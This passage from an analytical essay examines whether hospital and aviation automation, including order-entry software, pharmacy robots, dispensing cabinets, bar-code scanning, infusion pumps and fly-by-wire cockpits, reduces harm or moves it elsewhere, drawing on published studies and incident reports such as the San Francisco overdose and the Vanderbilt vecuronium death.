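The University of California's medical center in San Francisco has already removed a person from its safety checks, as reduced crews would in aviation. It stopped having a pharmacist check the drugs that its packaging robot prepared, because the robot was so accurate. In 2013 the robot correctly filled a mistaken order for 38½ antibiotic tablets for a boy who needed one.

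Hospitals have added machines at nearly every step between the prescription and the patient, usually to stop a familiar human error. Most of these machines compare one record with another, so they cannot catch an error in the record they use as the standard.

### Order entry

Hospitals adopted computerized order entry mainly to reduce prescribing errors. Typed orders are legible, reach the pharmacy faster and let software check each drug against the patient's record. Early studies reported that order entry reduced errors by 17 to 81 percent, but few looked for errors that the software might cause.

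Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, studied a 750-bed US teaching hospital from 2002 to 2004. They interviewed and observed doctors, nurses and pharmacists, held five focus groups, and surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88 percent of those who regularly ordered drugs on the system. They had set out to study stress and other sources of prescribing errors, and identified the software as a possible source only during the interviews.

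"Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors" (2005) describes 22 ways in which a hospital's computerized ordering system made errors more likely. For example, the order screen listed drugs in the sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors mistook these for recommended doses. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg units, a doctor might order 10 mg. Ordering a new dose did not cancel the old one, so a patient could receive both. An intern who entered an order for "tomorrow" just after midnight delayed the drug by a day. A doctor might have to go through 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs.

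The survey asked the junior doctors how often they had met some of these problems in the previous three months:

| Problem | At least once | A few times a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| Used the screen to judge the low dose of an unfamiliar drug | 73% | 38% |
| Cancelled a drug hours late because of the fragmented display | 51% | 22% |
| Saw an unintended gap in antibiotic treatment | 83% | 40% |
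| Could not quickly tell which patient an order was for | 55% | 23% |
| Was unsure of a patient's drugs because of multiple displays | 72% | 46% |
| Had difficulty specifying a drug | 92% | 54% |

Koppel and colleagues write in their abstract that three quarters of the doctors observed each of these risks, "indicating that they occur weekly or more often". Their own figures don't support this, because on average roughly three quarters had met a problem at least once in three months, and far fewer met one weekly. The survey also measured opportunities for error, not wrong doses or injured patients, and did not compare the system with paper orders. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4 percent.

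Critics quickly objected that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the one hospital in the study no longer used it (American Medical News, 2005). The director of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which had funded the research, also warned against applying the results to the whole industry, according to the agency's *Patient Safety/Quality*. Koppel and colleagues had already responded to some of this criticism, pointing out that the system had once held as much as 60 percent of the market and saying they saw no reason to think it was worse than its competitors.

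Later evidence from more hospitals suggests that the problems extended beyond one old product. A review of 2,522 reports of ordering errors from six sites found that 51.9 percent were related to order entry, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use*. Common failures included orders that did not reach the right place, wrong doses and duplicates, according to *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*. The researchers could assign a cause in only 31 percent of the reports related to order entry. The 51.9 percent figure does not show that the software caused half of the errors, because staff report only some errors and nearly every order may go through a computer.

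Order entry also removes one reason for a pharmacist to check a dose with the doctor. A pharmacist who cannot read a handwritten dose has to call, but a typed dose is legible even when it is wrong.

### Why clinicians dismiss warnings

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that do not matter. O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, a chapter from the physician Robert Wachter's book *The Digital Doctor*, describes a junior doctor in San Francisco who found the alerts a constant nuisance. Even ordering Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child triggered one.

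Rare hazards make most warnings false, as in the earlier example with 510 warnings. In general, if p is the share of orders that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous orders that the software flags and f is the share of safe orders it flags by mistake, the share of warnings that are true is

sp/(sp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose that 1 order in 500 is dangerous, and that the software flags 90 percent of dangerous orders and 10 percent of safe ones. In 10,000 orders, it flags 18 of the 20 dangerous orders but also 998 safe ones, so only 1.8 percent of the warnings are correct. If each warning takes a doctor ten seconds to consider, doctors spend almost three hours to find 18 dangerous orders.

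An override rate alone cannot prove alert fatigue, because doctors who judged every warning in this example correctly would still override 98 percent of them. The damage occurs when they also override some of the 18 true warnings, so a hospital has to examine which warnings doctors override, not just how many.

A hospital can make the warnings narrower. In the following comparison, the narrow setting flags only 75 percent of dangerous orders but also only 1 percent of safe ones. It assumes that doctors heed 30 percent of the true warnings under the broad setting and 80 percent under the narrow one:

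| | Broad warnings | Narrow warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Safe orders flagged | 998 | 100 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 1.8% | 13% |
| Dangerous orders that doctors correct | 5.4 | 12 |

The narrow setting prevents more than twice as many dangerous orders because doctors pay more attention to its warnings. If they paid the same attention to warnings from both settings, the narrow one would prevent fewer. A trial that removes warnings therefore cannot be judged a success just because warnings fell. It has to count the dangerous orders that get through, including those that no longer set off a warning.

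In the hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied, allergy warnings appeared only after the doctor had ordered the drug. Some doctors ignored them, partly because changing an order was awkward, and left the allergy check to the pharmacist.

But pharmacists can dismiss warnings too. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient who moved to a rehabilitation facility with an order for ten times her usual dose of digoxin, a heart drug. Her home medication list had given the dose without a unit. The new facility's software accepted only micrograms, so a doctor correctly converted the wrong dose to 625 micrograms, when it should have been about 62. The pharmacist got a warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose, but overrode it without calling the doctor, although hospital policy required the call. The patient died. The override fits alert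 fatigue, but a pharmacist who had seen few warnings might also have assumed that the hospital had a reason for the dose.

Software can block an order completely, which is called a hard stop. Hard stops work best for doses that no patient could need. They are riskier for two drugs that interact, because a patient may need both, and a doctor who is right to order them then has to spend time getting around the block.

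### The packaging robot and the San Francisco overdose

Pharmacy robots replace people who pick drugs off shelves, a repetitive job in which it is easy to pick the wrong package. The San Francisco hospital installed its robot in 2010 for $7 million. The robot collected pills, sealed them in bar-coded packages and bundled the packages for delivery to the wards. Rough Type, Nicholas Carr's blog, quotes the hospital's chief executive calling the robot a first step in "eliminating the potential for human error".

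In July 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia came to the hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease that caused frequent infections, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015), and took the antibiotic Septra. The doctor wanted him to have one tablet containing 160 mg of the ingredient used to calculate the dose. But the order form was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by his weight of about 38.5 kg:

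160 × 38.5 = 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets.

Since each tablet contained 160 mg, the error produced one tablet for every kilogram of body weight.

The order set off warnings, but the doctor and the pharmacist both dismissed them. The robot then packaged all 38½ tablets, and a technician only had to put them in the right bin. The pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because "you're paying so much money because it's so accurate".

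The nurse who received the pills had worked at the hospital for ten months and thought the dose was high. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research study. She scanned the first package, and the software confirmed the dose. The boy swallowed all the pills, which filled half a cup. He later had a seizure but survived.

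Carr attributes the nurse's decision to automation bias, but, as in the Canadian case, she may have trusted the doctor and the pharmacist as much as the software.

The hospital's checks were not independent. If four independent checks each missed 10 percent of errors, only 1 error in 10,000 would get past them all. But the robot and the scan only compared the tablets with the order, which was itself wrong, like the matching records in the insulin near miss. Only the doctor and the pharmacist, by responding to the warnings, could have caught the error. If each independently missed 10 percent of errors, 1 in 100 would get past both, but if alert fatigue raised each one's miss rate to 90 percent, 81 in 100 would.

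A robot can pick pills more accurately than a technician and still be a poor replacement, because a technician counting out 38 tablets for a child would probably have asked why. The hospital could have addressed this hazard without automating more of the work, by showing the dose as a number of tablets before the doctor signed or by sending unusually large packages back to a pharmacist. A hard stop for impossible doses would have added automation, but of a simple kind.

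### Dispensing cabinets

Dispensing cabinets are meant to stop nurses from taking the wrong drug from an open shelf and to prevent delays caused by waiting for pharmacy deliveries. The emergency override gives nurses access to many drugs that are not on the patient's approved list.

Even without an override, a cabinet may release far too much of a drug. AHRQ PSNet, a US government collection of patient safety cases, describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of intravenous phenytoin as 8,000 mg. The drug came in 250 mg vials, so the correct dose needed four. The nurse took 32 vials from three cabinets and needed two infusion bags. The patient died within minutes of the infusion. The size of the dose became obvious only when other nurses saw the empty vials. A per-patient limit across all the cabinets could have prevented this, though a separate limit at each cabinet might not have.

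### The death at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville was waiting for a scan. She had come in two days earlier with bleeding in the brain but was alert. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her, so a doctor ordered 2 mg of Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam.

According to CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), an inspection report from the US agency that runs Medicare, the order entered the system at 2:47 pm and the pharmacy verified it two minutes later. A nurse looked for Versed on the patient's list but could not find it. She switched to the cabinet's override, typed "VE" and chose the first drug that appeared. At 2:59 she took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles used for breathing.

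The pharmacist had already approved the right drug when the nurse bypassed the approved list. The cabinet may have listed it as midazolam, which would explain why she could not find it under its brand name. If so, the override got her past a failed search but saved no time on pharmacist review.

The nurse was training a new colleague and talking to her about their next task, a swallowing test in the emergency department, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *A Healthcare Workers Worst Fear* (2022). She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but not the name on the front. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* notes another clue to the mix-up: Versed comes as a liquid, while vecuronium is a powder. In her account to the inspectors, the nurse did not mention scanning the vial or the patient's wristband.

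She gave the injection and left. The scanning department's nurses had declined to give the sedative because the patient would need monitoring, but the patient's regular nurse had told a technician that monitoring was unnecessary. The patient lay alone for perhaps half an hour. Staff could see her on a camera, but not clearly enough to tell whether she was breathing. A hospital porter found her unresponsive, and she died early the next morning.

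The nurse selected the wrong item from a list while distracted, much as the pharmacy worker in Canada chose diltiazem after typing "dil". Automation bias explains this error poorly, since the cabinet had not recommended vecuronium. The cabinet still contributed by allowing a search on two letters and treating a paralysing drug like any other. According to PSQH, the hospital classed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but had no specific precaution for removing it by override.

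The hospital dismissed the nurse in early January 2018. Later that month it convened a working group, which decided to take vecuronium off the cabinets' override list. The inspectors arrived only at the end of October, after a complaint. They found that the hospital's policies had no instructions for monitoring patients after giving them high-risk drugs, and that the hospital had not reported the death to the state health department as the law required. They concluded that patients were in immediate jeopardy, and the hospital risked losing Medicare payments.

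The hospital's corrective plan consisted mainly of procedures and training:

| Change | Type of response |
|---|---|
| Removing vecuronium from the override list | A stricter limit in existing automation |
| Rules for monitoring patients during transport and after high-risk drugs | New procedure |
| Compulsory online training, with a test, before staff could work after 3 December 2018 | Training |
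| Weekly checks of five patient records per unit for three months | Human oversight |
| Written duties for nurses who assist other nurses | Change in the organization of work |
| Review of serious incidents to decide which ones to report to the state | New procedure |

The agency accepted the plan on 29 November 2018, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018). Under the action hierarchy, removing vecuronium from the override list is probably the most dependable change for preventing the same mistake. But a doctor who urgently needs to paralyse a patient to insert a breathing tube may then have to wait for the drug. A hospital can reduce the risk of delay by keeping it in sealed emergency kits.

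ISMP has since recommended that cabinets require at least five letters in an override search, and manufacturers have added this as a software setting. Typing three letters, "VER", would have excluded vecuronium but could still bring up both Versed and verapamil, a heart drug. Longer searches take slightly more time and sometimes fail because people cannot spell the drug. They also do not prevent errors in which a nurse mistakenly searches for the wrong drug.

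Prosecutors later charged the nurse but not the hospital. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The case partly fits Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over, but this nurse could have prevented the death by reading the label. Prosecution can discourage other nurses from reporting their mistakes, and this nurse had admitted hers as soon as a colleague showed her the vial.

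### Bar-code administration

Bar-code scanning at administration is the last check, meant to ensure the right patient, drug, dose, route and time, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2011) made this kind of scanning a goal for a new dispensing system. Scanning offers no protection if a nurse has no working scanner or does not use it.

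Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, investigated why nurses in five US hospitals bypassed the scan. Between 2003 and 2006 they observed nurses giving drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and helped one hospital map how the process could fail. They also analysed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals.

Researchers found 15 kinds of workaround for bar-code medication systems. Nurses kept copies of patients' bar codes on doorframes, supply cupboards, clipboards and their own belts. Some scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package in a dose, so the system would not detect a different drug or strength in the others. Others muted the alarms to avoid waking patients. Sometimes the computer cart did not fit through the door, so a nurse scanned the patient inside the room while a warning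 about the wrong drug appeared in the corridor.

The researchers traced these habits to 31 causes, including wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, dead batteries, and failed wireless connections. Most of the causes had little to do with laziness. Some nurses had also stopped checking names and doses by eye because they relied on the scanner, which fits Parasuraman and colleagues' definition of complacency.

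The logs covered 307,698 doses. Nurses overrode the drug scan for 31,772 of them, or 10.3 percent, and the patient scan in 4.2 percent of cases. They gave these reasons:

| Reason | Drug scans | Patient scans |
|---|---|---|
| Would not scan, with no further explanation | 24,620 | 318 |
| Bar code missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Battery or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
| All other reasons | 1,515 | 752 |
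| Total | 31,772 | 6,035 |

Nurses attributed about 95 percent of the drug overrides to failed scans. These overrides differ from a doctor's decision to dismiss an allergy warning, and better labels and batteries would help more than telling nurses to take warnings seriously. But the largest category is vague, and a nurse who skipped the scan to save time could also have chosen it.

The more dangerous workarounds do not appear in the override logs. If a nurse scans a spare wristband at the desk, Koppel and colleagues count it as a successful scan. A hospital that disciplined nurses for overrides might therefore see its recorded override rate fall as spare wristbands became more common. Managers would think the check had become more reliable, even though the spare wristbands had made it easier to bypass.

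These results are old, but similar problems persist. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarizes a study by Mulac and colleagues, who watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs to 213 patients on two wards of a Norwegian hospital. The nurses did not follow the bar-code policy in more than half of the observations. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of nurses using electronic medication records, found that some memorized the drugs or worked from a printout because the computer stayed in the corridor. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative research, found that damaged bar codes, inflexible software and interruptions hindered the use of bar-code systems.

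A workaround is not necessarily an error, since a nurse who scans a spare wristband usually gives the right drug to the right patient and may do it to avoid giving a drug late. To measure the danger, researchers would have to observe doses being given and compare the error rates with and without workarounds, adjusting for how busy the ward is, because nurses probably use more workarounds when it is busy.

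### Infusion pumps

Some drugs go into a vein continuously for hours, so a mistake in the rate does more damage the longer it lasts. Older pumps delivered whatever rate a nurse typed, including one with a misplaced decimal point. Newer pumps contain a library of drugs with dose limits. A soft limit produces a warning that the nurse can override, while a hard limit stops the pump from starting.

Suppose a patient weighing 80 kg needs 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram per minute, which is 24 mg an hour. If the bag contains 1.6 mg per millilitre, the pump should run at

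24/1.6 = 15 ml per hour.

A nurse who types 50 micrograms instead of 5 will probably trigger a limit alert. But if the pharmacy sends a bag at twice the usual strength and the nurse selects the usual strength from the pump's drug library, the pump still runs at 15 ml per hour and the patient gets 48 mg an hour instead of 24. The screen shows a dose of 5, well within the limits, because the pump checks the numbers the nurse entered, not the liquid in the bag.

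A nurse can also run the pump without the library, for example when the drug is not in it or there is no time to search. The pump then gives no more protection than an older one. A hospital could reduce this workaround by keeping the library complete and easy to search.

Some hospitals connect the pump to the electronic order, so that the rate fills in automatically after the nurse scans the bag and the patient. This prevents typing errors and makes it harder to select the wrong strength. But it also sends a prescribing error straight to the pump, and the nurse no longer types in the rate, which is when an odd one might stand out. As with the San Francisco robot, the result depends on whether somebody still considers the dose before the machine acts on it.

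### What hospitals and pharmacies are adding now

Newer software uses artificial intelligence (AI) to compare orders with patterns in earlier ones instead of only applying fixed rules. It might learn that patients of a certain age and weight rarely receive a certain dose of a drug, and flag an order for that dose. Such a system would almost certainly have flagged the order for 38½ tablets, but the existing system also warned about it. To be an improvement, the newer software would have to produce fewer false alarms or get the doctor to stop.

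Software that learns from past orders to flag unusual ones can miss common mistakes and flag the right treatment for a rare disease. In the Canadian case, it would have classed 300 mg of diltiazem as an ordinary dose unless it also took the patient's seizures into account. Hospitals should test such software on mistakes that people make, not only on orders that differ obviously from the rest.

Cameras could check a drug where there is no bar-code scanner. A nurse or anaesthetist wears a camera that reads the label as they draw up the drug, and software compares the label with the drug they are supposed to give. At Vanderbilt, a camera that read "vecuronium" could have detected the error if the software had access to the order for midazolam.

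Camera warnings have the same base-rate problem as other warnings. Suppose a camera detects 99 percent of wrong vials and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of right ones. If people pick up the wrong vial once in every 1,000 injections, they will do so 100 times in 100,000 injections, and the camera will catch 99 of those errors. It will also raise 999 false alarms, so only about 1 warning in 11 will be true. That proportion is much better than in the prescribing example, but a buyer needs to know it as well as the 99 percent accuracy that a manufacturer might advertise.

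Automated pharmacies use robots for most of the work of filling prescriptions, not just packaging. They can reduce the average number of errors but cause the remaining ones to occur in batches. Suppose technicians filling prescriptions by hand make 100 scattered errors in 100,000 doses. A robot might make no picking errors, but a person has to load its containers, which hold 500 doses each, and puts the wrong drug in 1 container out of 10,000. The robot would then dispense an average of only 10 wrong doses per 100,000, but these errors would occur as a full container of 500 wrong doses about once in every 5 million. A bar-code check during loading would be a cheap way to prevent this, and a pharmacy also needs to be able to trace and recall every dose from a container.

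In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system can decide whether to renew some prescriptions for chronic conditions. This could prevent harm to patients who run out of a drug while waiting for a doctor. The risk is that the system renews a drug the patient should no longer take, perhaps because their kidneys have become weaker or another doctor has prescribed a drug that interacts with it. The system can only take into account changes that are in the record or that the patient reports.

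A short period of human review gives limited assurance. If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/250, or 1.2 percent. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 serious errors. The doctors might also become complacent, so some cases should contain deliberate errors to test whether they notice them.

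## Does automation reduce harm or move it elsewhere?

The San Francisco overdose and the death at Vanderbilt show that automated checks can fail, but the same machines may have protected thousands of other patients. Judging the overall effect requires comparing the faults that get past an operator using a machine with those that would get past an operator working alone.

### Counting the faults that nobody catches

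Suppose that automation handles a share a of faults and the operator catches a share d of the rest. The share that nobody catches is

(1 − a)(1 − d).

In the 1993 experiment on complacency, the better automated routine handled about 88 percent of malfunctions, and people who supervised a routine of constant reliability caught 33 percent of the ones it missed. With those figures, the missed share is 0.12 × 0.67, or about 8 percent. If an unaided operator would catch a share u of all faults, automation reduces the number missed only if

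(1 − a)(1 − d) < 1 − u.

For the automated system to be safer here, the unaided operator would have to catch less than 92 percent. A machine and a person who misses two thirds of its failures can therefore still be safer together than a fairly good operator working alone.

This calculation is only an illustration. The 33 percent figure pools people who supervised the good routine with people who supervised a much poorer one. If the same figure applies to the poorer routine, which handled about 56 percent of malfunctions, the share of malfunctions missed rises to 29 percent, and an unaided operator who caught more than 71 percent would do better without the routine. The operator's catch rate on the remaining faults, d, may also be low even without complacency, because a machine probably handles the easy faults and leaves the hard ones.

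Whether automation helps depends heavily on how well operators work without it. If an unaided operator would catch 90 percent of faults, automation that handles 88 percent is worth having as long as the operator catches at least 17 percent of the rest. If the unaided operator would catch 95 percent, the operator must catch at least 58 percent of the faults the automation misses. Measuring complacency alone is therefore not enough to determine whether automation helps.

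Faults also differ in how much damage they do. Suppose that 1,000 faults consist of 900 minor ones, each causing 1 unit of harm if missed, and 100 severe ones, each causing 50. An unaided operator catches 80 percent of both kinds. A machine handles 95 percent of the minor faults but only half of the severe ones, and its operator catches 33 percent of the rest:

| | Minor faults missed | Severe faults missed | Total missed | Total harm |
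|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 180 | 20 | 200 | 1,180 |
| Operator with the machine | 30 | 34 | 64 | about 1,700 |

Missed faults fall by about two thirds, but harm rises by more than 40 percent, so a hospital that counted only errors would report a success.

Automation can also create new faults. Suppose an unaided operator would miss 150 of 1,000 faults, while the operator and machine together miss 80. The machine can then add up to 70 uncaught faults before the benefit disappears. If the operator catches a third of the new faults, the machine can create up to 105. To tell whether automation has reduced harm or moved it, researchers have to count both old and new faults and weigh them by severity.

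### Airliner accidents by generation

Aviation has the longest record of results. In *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026), Airbus sorts Western-built passenger and cargo jets into four generations, mainly by their cockpit technology, and gives accident rates as ten-year averages. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.

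| Generation | Cockpit technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials and an early autopilot | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilot and autothrottle | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management computer | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 | 0.10 |

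In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces.

The rates behind the large drop from generation 2 to generation 3 come from different decades. Airbus plots a generation only while it makes more than a million flights a year, so the figures for the first two generations stop long before 2025. Engines, air traffic control and accident investigation improved in the meantime. Airlines also made training in teamwork and communication standard during the 1980s. Airbus gives part of the credit to regulation, training and safety culture.

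Generations 3 and 4 are easier to compare because both are still flying, but the newer aircraft may belong to different airlines and use different airports. Hull losses are a particularly poor basis for comparison. As Airbus points out, an old aircraft is worth less, so an insurer may write it off after damage that would have been worth repairing when it was new. Older generations would therefore have more hull losses even if they had the same accidents.

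Airbus also has an interest in the result. Fly-by-wire separates generation 4 from generation 3, and Airbus aircraft made 79 percent of generation 4 flights in 2025. Generation 4 aircraft are not more automated in every respect. Airbus places the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, so the two crashes in which automated software repeatedly pushed the nose down count toward the older generation's fatal accident rate. They make up only about a tenth of that rate, so moving them to generation 4 would not reverse the comparison.

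A single accident changes the fatal accident rate more for generation 4 aircraft. They made about 21 million flights in 2025 and fewer in earlier years, so they may have made about 150 million over the decade. Excluding accidents that killed only people on the ground, their fatal accident rate is 0.02 per million flights, or about three accidents. The crash of Air India 171, a generation 4 aircraft, would be a fourth, but Airbus excludes it until investigators establish the cause. Airbus also excludes sabotage and suicide, so its figures could not show harm from a locked cockpit door that keeps help from reaching the controls.

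### Which accidents became rarer

Rates for each type of accident are a better test of whether automation reduces harm than overall accident rates. Better training or air traffic control should reduce many kinds of accident, whereas a terrain warning should mainly stop aircraft from flying into terrain.

Airbus reports that the rate of fatal crashes in which a controlled aircraft flew into terrain was 87 percent lower for generation 3 jets than for generation 2 jets. Across all jets, this rate fell by 94 percent over the past 20 years, while the share of flights with both a flight management computer and a map-based terrain warning grew from 68 to 99 percent. If these crashes happened only on flights without this equipment, reducing such flights from 32 to 1 percent of the total would cut the rate by 97 percent. The observed fall is close to this, although unequipped aircraft probably also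 flew to more difficult airports.

Fatal accidents in which the crew lost control in flight were 91 percent less frequent in generation 4 aircraft than in generation 3. Flight envelope protection should prevent such accidents. However, accidents in which an aircraft left the runway also became 60 percent less frequent, and Airbus says only 18 percent of aircraft have its dedicated overrun-prevention system. Something other than that system must explain much of the improvement in runway accidents.

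The runway accidents provide a rough control. If general improvements cut every kind of accident by 60 percent between the two generations, 40 out of every 100 would remain. Accidents from loss of control fell to 9 out of 100, a further reduction of about 78 percent. Flight envelope protection is a good candidate to explain most of this extra reduction, but the method assumes that general improvements affect both kinds of accident equally.

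Generation 4 jets had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the most recent decade, compared with 0.06 per million flights for generation 3. A run of 150 million flights without such an accident is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.02 per million, but that is still below the generation 3 rate, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

Crashes such as Air France 447 and Asiana 214 show that highly automated airliners can still fail in ways that confuse their crews. Both planes were generation 4 aircraft, and Airbus's long-run accident totals include crashes of this kind. Automation may have caused some new accidents on these aircraft, but far too few to offset the overall improvement.

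Accident rates measure only part of the change in harm. A study of 1,036 accidents between 1968 and 2007, funded by the FAA and Transport Canada, found that accidents became less frequent and that more of the people in them survived. Better seats, fire protection and evacuation can save lives after a crash without preventing cockpit errors.

The accident rate can also fall while deaths rise. According to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), airlines had 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024, while deaths rose from 244 to 394. The International Air Transport Association attributed the increase to two crashes, one of them Air India 171. A single year is therefore a poor guide to the trend in either measure.

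### Glass cockpits in light aircraft

Light aircraft provide a more direct comparison because, over a short period, manufacturers sold similar models with either separate dials or glass cockpits. A glass cockpit replaces the dials with computer screens, often with a moving map and an integrated autopilot. The results of this comparison were much less encouraging than the airliner figures.

For *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010), the NTSB compared 5,516 aircraft with glass cockpits and 2,848 with conventional instruments, all built from 2002 to 2006. They had 266 accidents between 2002 and 2008, of which 62 were fatal, as Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* reports in its summary. Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?* gives the rates for 2006 and 2007, the years with survey data on flying hours:

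| | Glass cockpit | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The total accident rates were nearly the same, but the fatal accident rate was more than twice as high with glass cockpits. The NTSB cautioned that the fatal accident rates were based on small numbers. SKYbrary's *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2022) reproduces the NTSB's conclusion that the new displays had not significantly improved safety.

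Pilots used the two groups of aircraft differently. Those who had accidents in aircraft with glass cockpits were older and more highly qualified and had more flying hours, so general inexperience does not explain the higher fatal accident rate. They may still have been new to the displays. The records of their experience in each aircraft model did not distinguish between cockpit types, so they cannot rule this out.

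The type of flight explains only part of the difference. Training flights had equally low fatal accident rates in both groups, so a group that did more training would look safer. But aircraft with glass cockpits had a higher fatal accident rate even when only personal and business flights were compared, and in both good and bad weather. Pilots with better displays may have attempted more demanding trips within each of these categories.

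An earlier report in General Aviation News (2007) suggests the same. It said that light aircraft with glass cockpits (advanced displays) had fewer accidents involving fuel starvation and manoeuvring flight, but did up to three times worse in weather-related accidents. Weather accounted for nearly 45 percent of fatal accidents in these aircraft, compared with 16 percent in light aircraft generally.

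If weather accidents had stayed constant, all other fatal accidents would have had to fall by about 77 percent to raise the share from 16 to 45 percent, which is implausible. The report also found higher rates. These findings are the clearest sign in aviation of harm moving from one kind of accident to another. A map that helps pilots keep track of their position may also encourage them to fly into cloud, where a mistake is more likely to be fatal.

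The new displays also failed in different ways. Flight Safety Foundation describes an accident in which a blocked airspeed probe removed the altitude and climb rate from the pilot's screen as well as the airspeed. Conventional instruments would have lost only the airspeed. The screen indicated that a computer had failed but not why, or whether the pilot could fix the problem in flight.

Aviation Safety, a magazine for pilots, reports that the NTSB blamed complexity and the lack of standard designs. Airline pilots train on the particular aircraft they fly, but the FAA did not require light-aircraft pilots to train on a particular glass cockpit, and its written test did not cover electronic displays. The NTSB asked the FAA to change the test and improve training materials, but did not call for removing the displays.

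A 2012 study by AOPA's safety institute weakens the case that glass cockpits were themselves dangerous. It tracked more than 20,000 aircraft built between 1996 and 2010, roughly half of them with glass cockpits (General Aviation News, 2012). The study found that differences between classes of aircraft, such as engine power, mattered much more than the instruments, and that glass displays had a negligible effect among similar aircraft.

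The larger study had no flying hours for each model, so it counted accidents per aircraft per year. If owners flew their glass-cockpit aircraft more, this measure would make those aircraft look less safe than they were. Still, in every type of aircraft studied, glass versions had more accidents during take-off, landing and abandoned landings. AOPA could not establish why, but suggested that pilots may find a moving scale on a screen harder to read than a needle. The two studies give no good evidence of a net benefit and only weak evidence of net harm.

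### Electronic prescribing for adults

Researchers usually count medication errors rather than injuries, because injuries are rarer and harder to identify. Errors range from an illegible order to a fatal dose. Potential harm is a judgement of what an error could do if nobody stopped it, while actual harm requires evidence that the error injured a patient. These measures can produce different results for the same software.

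In 1998, Bates and colleagues reported that order entry reduced serious medication errors, but much of the early evidence came from a few hospitals that had written their own software. In *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (2012), Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues tested two commercial products. Outside pharmacists reviewed the records of 3,291 admissions to two Sydney hospitals, from before and after the change from paper. Three wards at one hospital stayed on paper as controls.

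Errors per admission fell by 66, 58 and 61 percent on the three wards that adopted the software. On the control wards, they fell by 11 to 20 percent, which could have been chance. The benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest, because most of the reduction was in procedural errors such as unclear or incomplete orders, which software can almost eliminate by requiring every field.

Clinical errors, such as the wrong drug or dose, became more frequent on all three wards, although only one increase was statistically significant. Westbrook and colleagues classed 358 errors as software-related, meaning that the software's design or functions contributed to them, such as when someone chose an unsuitable drug next to the right one in a menu. According to the published counts, these errors made up about 35 percent of all errors after the change and 40 percent of clinical errors. Without them,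 clinical errors would have fallen at both hospitals.

The new errors tended to be less severe. Serious errors fell 44 percent, from 0.25 to 0.14 per admission. Fewer procedural errors accounted for about two thirds of that fall, and the fall in serious clinical errors was small enough to be due to chance. The software therefore probably reduced the danger to patients, but by much less than it reduced total errors. Westbrook and colleagues did not measure how many patients the errors injured.

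### A staged trial in a children's hospital

Children's doses often depend on weight and age, which makes prescribing harder. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, ran a trial in an Australian children's hospital that introduced electronic prescribing to eight groups in random order. Some wards still used paper while the system was being introduced, so the researchers could separate the software's effect from other changes in the hospital. They reviewed 35,260 orders for 4,821 patients, including a sample from a year after the change.

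| | Paper | First 70 days | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical prescribing errors per 100 orders | 14.5 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| Potentially harmful errors per 100 orders | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Errors linked to actual harm per 1,000 orders | 1.5 | 1.6 | Not measured |

These are raw rates. After adjusting for differences such as patients' age, Westbrook and colleagues found no clear change in the number of errors during the first 70 days, but a 62 percent increase in potentially harmful ones. A year later, errors were 36 percent below the level under the paper system, but the rate of potentially harmful errors had only returned to about its original level.

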